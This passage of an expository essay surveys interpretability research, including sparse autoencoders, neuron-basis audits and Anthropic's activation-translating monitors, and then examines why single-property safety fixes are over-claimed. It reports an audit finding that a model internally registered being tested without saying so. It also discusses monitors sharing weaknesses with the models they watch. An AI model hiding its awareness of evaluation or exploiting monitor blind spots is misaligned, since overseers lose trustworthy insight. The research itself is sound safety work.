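Nobody could remove superposition from a large language model, so most practical work used sparse autoencoders to separate the superposed features after training. As Bereska and colleagues recount, Anthropic extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4. Changing such features predictably changed a model's behaviour.

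But the autoencoders lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction typically makes a language model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of features requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which may lose even more information.

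The missing information matters for practical tasks. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. A Google DeepMind team reported in March 2025 that probes using autoencoder features cope worse with distribution shift than probes using raw activations. They should cope better if the features are the model's real concepts. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the result on eight shifted datasets with two small language models. In one of them, Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder captured only 54% of the variance in the activations with 20 active features, and only 70% with 160.

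*Feature absorption* is part of the problem. Training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a feature labeled "words starting with S" may cover only short words starting with S, while other features cover the rest. The reconstruction stays accurate, but a person who trusts the label will miss cases. Narayanaswamy and colleagues reduced absorption by randomly replacing words in the autoencoder's training text with an ellipsis, which breaks up common word combinations. The probes' average scores under distribution shift rose by about 1.5% and 2.4%, but probes on raw activations still did better.

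It is also difficult to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) compared the usual quality measures for autoencoders trained on vision models. The measures correlated neither with one another nor with an automatic interpretability score that the researchers had checked against human judgments. Méloux and colleagues warn about readable features in untrained networks, which raise the same difficulty. One proposed reason is that the input data already contain many sparse features, which random layers largely preserve.

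Researchers who had found good features would still have to explain the connections between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, by Olah, Turner and Conerly of Anthropic (2025), describes connections that do nothing useful and arise only because features overlap. These connections are a central obstacle to moving from explaining a single answer to explaining the network in general. In this sense superposition does make networks opaque, and a dictionary of features doesn't remove the problem.

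After the negative results, Smith and the rest of the DeepMind team decided to work on problems that bear directly on safety and to measure progress by experiment. Anthropic researchers developed a different kind of autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

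### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups questioned whether superposition was the main reason models are opaque. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely using its MLP neurons as using autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits.

The boldest version of the argument appeared in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, who had helped to discover the original evidence for superposition. Its preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of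 neurons interpretable in an earlier model. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

Cammarata also reinterprets the classic examples. In 2019, Chris Olah and Cammarata found that a car feature in the image network InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took this for superposition. The theory requires a later part of the network to read that combination back out, and Cammarata now says none does. InceptionV1 also had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds, and did not combine unrelated things.

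On this account, a seemingly random mixture of triggers often develops gradually. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

The 90% figure depends on judgment, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it, and with what counts as one job. The remainder could also matter, because 2% to 4% of the poles in a model with a million neurons is 40,000 to 80,000, and the behaviours that worry safety researchers may well be rare.

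Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written through Anthropic's fellowship programme, by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but both times the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Whether "John" is a single concept here is debatable, and someone monitoring the model for hacking would want to know whether it meant the tool or the Gospel author.

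The practical tests were encouraging but not decisive. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also helped show that most unlearning methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

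Other researchers doubt how far the argument extends. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. The evidence for sparsity came from one model, in which keeping only the strongest 8% or so of the neurons in the relevant parts raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed for each token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, a person would have more of them to read for each token in a larger model.

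The blogger testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers originally wanted to understand networks to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

Superposition can also exist in a network whose neurons are readable. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a list of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for those tokens can't all be at right angles. Features can overlap there even if every MLP neuron represents a single feature. The neuron studies are therefore mainly evidence about opacity. If they are right, superposition was never the main obstacle to reading a network, though it may still contribute to adversarial examples.

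### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had done more than any other to develop the theory of superposition and the tools for undoing it. On 3 December 2026 it announced that over the past year it had shifted its priorities away from a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Lindsey explains that current safety work needs help sooner than such an account could provide it. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Investigators also need to know what a model was computing when it attacked a real system or tried to hide a forbidden action.

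The complete account has proved difficult to obtain, but translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production. These monitors don't require removing superposition first, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

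## Why researchers keep proposing a single property as the solution

Since 1992, researchers have put their hopes in seven different properties or training methods, and each time testing confirmed narrower benefits than they had expected. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. Researchers should keep looking for common causes if failures often share them, but if the pattern comes mainly from loose wording or from what conferences reward, readers should be suspicious of any new candidate from the start.

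### Failures that share a cause

Looking for a common cause is ordinary good science. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science helps people understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts they have to accept. One of his examples is the kinetic theory of gases. Physicists knew how a gas's pressure, volume and temperature are related, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat it takes to warm them, but these facts were unconnected until the theory derived all three from the assumption that gases consist of molecules obeying the laws of mechanics. The same laws also explain the orbits of planets and the fall of a stone. Friedman thought that if the theory had explained only the first fact, it would just have replaced one brute fact with another.

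Philip Kitcher offered a different version in 1981, in which a good theory lets scientists derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* classes both accounts as "unificationist".

One objection is that nobody can say exactly what counts as one fact. Anyone can join four laws with the word "and" and call the result one law. Friedman replied that such a sentence still counts as four laws if people can have grounds for accepting one part that aren't grounds for accepting the whole, but he admitted that he couldn't say much about what makes grounds separate. Another objection is that a unifying fact need not be a cause. A falling barometer predicts wind, rain and rough seas, but changing its reading wouldn't prevent them. Even if a world with fewer independent facts would be easier to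 understand, that isn't evidence that few independent facts explain neural networks.

The barometer objection matters most for safety, because an engineer needs a property that affects the outcome when changed. A few findings pass this test, including the link that Srinivas and colleagues found between readable gradients and low sensitivity to changes that lead away from natural pictures. The link held when they reduced sensitivity in different ways, and it also explains why too much robustness makes the gradients less readable. One cause accounts for several results, much as in Friedman's example.

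Superposition passes this test only in part. Stevinson and colleagues used it to correctly predict the direction of attacks on toy models. But explaining the longer list of findings that Gorton and Lewis attribute to superposition requires extra assumptions, for instance that perturbations contain traces of useful features. The more such assumptions a theory needs, the closer it comes to being a set of separate explanations.

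Experiments therefore support the view that some failures have a common cause. The view that most of them do is still informed opinion.

### Regularization

Several properties can also improve together without any of them causing the others. *Regularization* is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting the training examples too closely, usually by penalizing complicated or extreme solutions. A common form adds a penalty $\Omega(w)$ to the training loss:

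$$\min_w \; L(w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a 2023 debate about adversarial examples, one suggestion was that robustness and interpretability go together because both result from regularization. The evidence at the time could neither confirm this nor rule it out.

Many of these proposals contain a regularizer. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$ on each weight, the most probable setting of the weights minimizes the loss plus $\sum_i w_i^2/2s^2$, which is ordinary weight decay. The 1997 flat-minimum algorithm and β-VAE add their own penalties, and Lipschitz training limits how far the weights can stretch a vector.

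Adversarial training does something similar, as a linear classifier shows. Its score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and the sign of the score gives the answer. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ can push the score toward the wrong side by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

With weights of 1, −2 and 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attack moves the score by $0.1 \times (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6$. Training on the worst case therefore favours small weights, as a penalty on their size would.

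Smaller weights improve several measurements at once. Suppose the classifier gives an example a score of 4, which corresponds to 98% confidence. Halving every weight reduces the confidence to 88% and halves both the gradient with respect to the input and the Lipschitz constant. If the classifier was overconfident, its calibration also improves. As with temperature scaling, its decisions and its resistance to attack stay the same. A researcher who looked only at the measurements that improved might conclude that smoothness had reduced overconfidence, when the smaller weights caused both changes.

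For linear models, this follows from simple mathematics. For deep networks, the claim that regularization explains most joint improvements is an opinion, and the earlier experiments give it mixed support. The finding that gradient penalties and noisy training images can substitute for adversarial training supports it. But Mason-Williams and colleagues found that weight decay, a standard regularizer, hardly improved calibration or accuracy on corrupted images. Yang and colleagues also found that more sampling steps made their joint energy-based model better at detecting unfamiliar faces but easier to attack. Regularization is a good reason to distrust a correlation between two safety measures, but we can't use it to predict which regularizer will improve which measure.

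### One word for several measurements

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) borrows Marvin Minsky's term *suitcase word* for a word that packs several meanings together. Its examples include "interpretability", which has no agreed definition, and "generalization", which can mean good performance on new examples from the same source, on a different population, or in the real world. People who confuse these meanings of "generalization" overestimate what a system can do.

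"Robust" also has several meanings. A model can be robust to small adversarial changes, to blur and noise, or to new camera locations. In ImageNet experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained network was robust to adversarial changes but handled blur and noise worse than an ordinary network. "Interpretable" is similarly ambiguous, because it can describe a network's units or the synthetic images used to study them. In tests by Zimmermann and colleagues, adversarial training seemed to improve the images more than the units.

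Even a technical term can have more than one definition, and using the term can hide which one a researcher chose. For example, Grabinski and colleagues used "overconfidence" to mean confidence in wrong answers, which even a perfectly calibrated network can have. Different measures of disentanglement sometimes ranked the same two models in opposite orders.

The data show that these measurements diverge. It is harder to show that the shared word misleads people, because that would take an experiment on readers. *RIGOURATE* (2026) comes close. It uses language models to compare claims in the abstracts and introductions of papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, with the evidence later in the same paper. It describes overstated claims as rarely false outright but often stronger than the evidence warrants, and broad claims usually differ from their narrow versions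 in the same way. In a case study, overstatement often came from missing detail and from phrasing, so many broad claims may begin as careless sentences rather than considered predictions.

### Small experiments and expensive checks

A small experiment can make a broad claim plausible. Toy models with 100 features suggested that superposition makes networks fragile, and tests on computer-drawn hearts and ovals suggested that β-VAE finds the true factors of variation. Testing such claims properly took far more computing. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, and Izmailov and colleagues needed 512 chips to get close to the true Bayesian posterior.

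Audits of recent papers give dollar figures for this difference. SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used AI to rerun experiments from the papers chosen for talks at the 2026 ICML conference. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

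Checking only the central result can take much less. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked AI agents to reproduce one main result from each of 100 papers, and chose the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's claim. They limited the computation to 96 hours on an H100 chip, or $192 at the rate they used. Such an experiment tests the narrow version of the claim but gives no information about larger models, which the broad version usually depends on.

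The computing needed to replicate results does more to explain why doubtful claims last than why people make them. Some of the strongest objections required no computing. Two weights are enough to show that sharpness can change while a network's function stays the same, but Dinh and colleagues didn't publish the general argument until 20 years after *Flat Minima*. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999, long before β-VAE, that data alone can't identify independent factors. The amount of computing replication takes is well documented, but it can't explain why these objections had so little influence at first.

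### What publication rewards

Lipton and Steinhardt describe two habits that make a broad claim look better supported than it is. One is presenting speculation as explanation. The inventors of batch normalization said that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", a term they never defined precisely enough to test, and later authors repeated this as established fact. Steinhardt gives an example from one of his own papers, which said that many irrelevant features give an attacker more room but reported no experiment to test this.

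The other habit is to change several things at once and credit the most interesting one. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study by Melis and colleagues, which found that a series of improvements to language models came from better-tuned training settings instead of the new designs. With the right settings, a design from 1997 did best. Similarly, sharpness-aware minimization raises accuracy, but Wen and colleagues found that it can reach good solutions even where flatness doesn't distinguish them from bad ones.

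Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that these habits spread because of the field's rapid growth, overworked reviewers, and attention from journalists and investors, though they label this explanation speculation.

Psychology has better data on such habits because it had to confront them after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to reporting results selectively and 54% to inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results. They note that researchers could easily run the same survey in machine learning, but warn that the comparison has limits because machine learning is mainly an applied field.

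Selective reporting could produce single-fix claims even if everyone measured honestly. Suppose a change to training has no real effect, and each of five safety scores is independently as likely to rise as to fall. All five will rise about once in 32 attempts. If 100 groups try such changes and publish only when every score rises, readers will see about three methods that seem to improve everything. Chance does not explain the results of PixMix, which halved some errors, but it could explain smaller gains. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) cites research in which variation from the choice of data and settings was often as large as the reported improvement. It also reports that the share of papers at major conferences claiming state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts is often above 30%.

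Several groups have recently measured how well published results hold up:

- In 2019, Edward Raff reported trying to rebuild 255 papers without using their authors' code.
- In 2026, volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, as described by Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.
- Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 100 papers with their code.

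| Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 | 162 reproduced |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | 100 | Best agent reproduced 41% with code, data and trained weights available, 27% without the weights, 15% without code |
| SAI | 105 | 34 reproduced more than 40% of their claims, 8 more than 80% |
| Abid | 2,226 | 51% had at least one verified claim, 23% at least one falsified or contested |
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 | 87 had released code; for 8, the agent found the code behind every result it traced |

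These figures are easy to misread. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average. Many failures therefore reflect agents that gave up or made mistakes. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) examined 133 figures and tables and judged that 68 of 85 unsuccessful checks gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. They also mention an ICML result that volunteers declared false before the organizers noticed that the two runtimes were in different units.

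Reproducing a number is different from confirming the conclusion drawn from it. Bell and Kampman call the first *methodological* and the second *inferential* reproducibility. Many of the claims in this history would pass the first test. The cold posterior effect, for example, was reproducible, but data augmentation turned out to explain most of it. The audits therefore show that checking is weak, but they are only indirect evidence that publication favours broad claims.

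Some evidence suggests that publishing incentives discourage single-property proposals. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) says that simple methods have become hard to publish because reviewers complain of a lack of technical novelty. This claim is based on experience rather than measurement, but if it is right, reviewers should dislike a proposal to change just one thing. Researchers were also able to publish the refutations of flatness and unsupervised disentanglement. Incentives probably affect how boldly researchers describe a property more than whether they look for one. Kristiadi and colleagues stated limits in the body of their paper, but a title can easily leave such limits out.

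### One property or many defences

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep looking for a single solution. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem. He compares AI safety with computer security, which relies on *defence in depth*, several imperfect safeguards that each catch some of what the others miss. He also argues that an insight needs infrastructure before it can help. For example, finding a software flaw is of little use without a way to send users signed updates. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that files are unaltered, had weaknesses, yet many systems still used it in 2020. For the same reason, Barak considers interpretability useful but neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He presents these views as his opinion and says he deliberately left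 out the caveats.

Others still expect one property to solve most of the problem. Bengio and colleagues base their safety case on a predictor whose training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, and Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, one reader cites an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, who trained a model to judge its answers against written principles. Training with the single principle "do what's best for humanity" made the model about as harmless as training with a long list of specific rules. Another commenter would aim alignment mainly at corrigibility, the willingness to follow instructions and accept correction.

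The experiment by Kundu and colleagues is evidence that a model can generalize from one broad aim. But it measured harmlessness, and a harmless model can still be badly calibrated or easy to trick. Barak answered that he too wants models to care about people, but he wants them to follow clear instructions first and use general principles where the instructions are ambiguous or incomplete.

The best reason for Barak's position is that different failures need different remedies. Temperature scaling, for example, can fix a model's calibration but doesn't make it more robust. With defence in depth, a mistaken idea also does less harm, because the other safeguards remain.

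The best argument for seeking a single property is that layered safeguards catch what the others miss only if they fail separately. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent. But if 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, at least 5% will get through, and a fourth safeguard with the same weakness won't help. This matters in practice because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, and a monitor may be a network much like the model it watches. Removing a shared weakness could therefore help more than adding another layer. So even someone who agrees with Barak has reason to study common causes of failure, though not to rely on having found one.

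### What a testable claim would report

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. For a single-fix claim, that would mean reporting at least the following:

1. **A measure of the property that stays the same when the network's behaviour does.** The early measures of flatness failed here, because rescaling the weights changed them.
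2. **A separate prediction for each benefit.** "More robust" is too vague. A useful prediction names the attack or the kind of shift and the expected size of the gain, and also says which safety measures should stay the same or get worse.
3. **More than one way of changing the property, with controls.** One control should be an ordinary regularizer and another should be temperature scaling. The networks should be about equally accurate, so that a general gain in capability can't explain the result.
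4. **Results across all reasonable settings.** Bell and Kampman recommend a *multiverse analysis*, which repeats the analysis for every defensible choice instead of the one that worked best. For disentanglement, it would have shown early on how much depended on the random seed.
5. **Several model sizes.** Two points can't show whether a benefit is shrinking or levelling off. If a larger test is too expensive, its estimated cost would tell readers what evidence is missing.
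6. **A result that would count against the claim.** Authors can put this on record before the experiment, a practice called *preregistration*.

Preregistration suits confirmatory research better than exploratory research, and Bell and Kampman note a debate over whether it works for computational research. As a compromise, researchers can explore freely and then preregister a final test. Critics also need somewhere to publish when a claim fails, and *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) proposes a regular place for them at conferences.

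Demanding all of this from every paper would have drawbacks. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the 2012 paper behind the breakthrough in image recognition combined several techniques without testing each one, and some later proved unnecessary. Waiting for those tests might not have been worth the delay. They would rather see an unusual idea published than have their own rules prevent it, provided that readers can tell which parts are speculation. As a good example, they cite the paper that introduced dropout, which compares the method at length with sexual reproduction but keeps the comparison in a section headed "Motivation".
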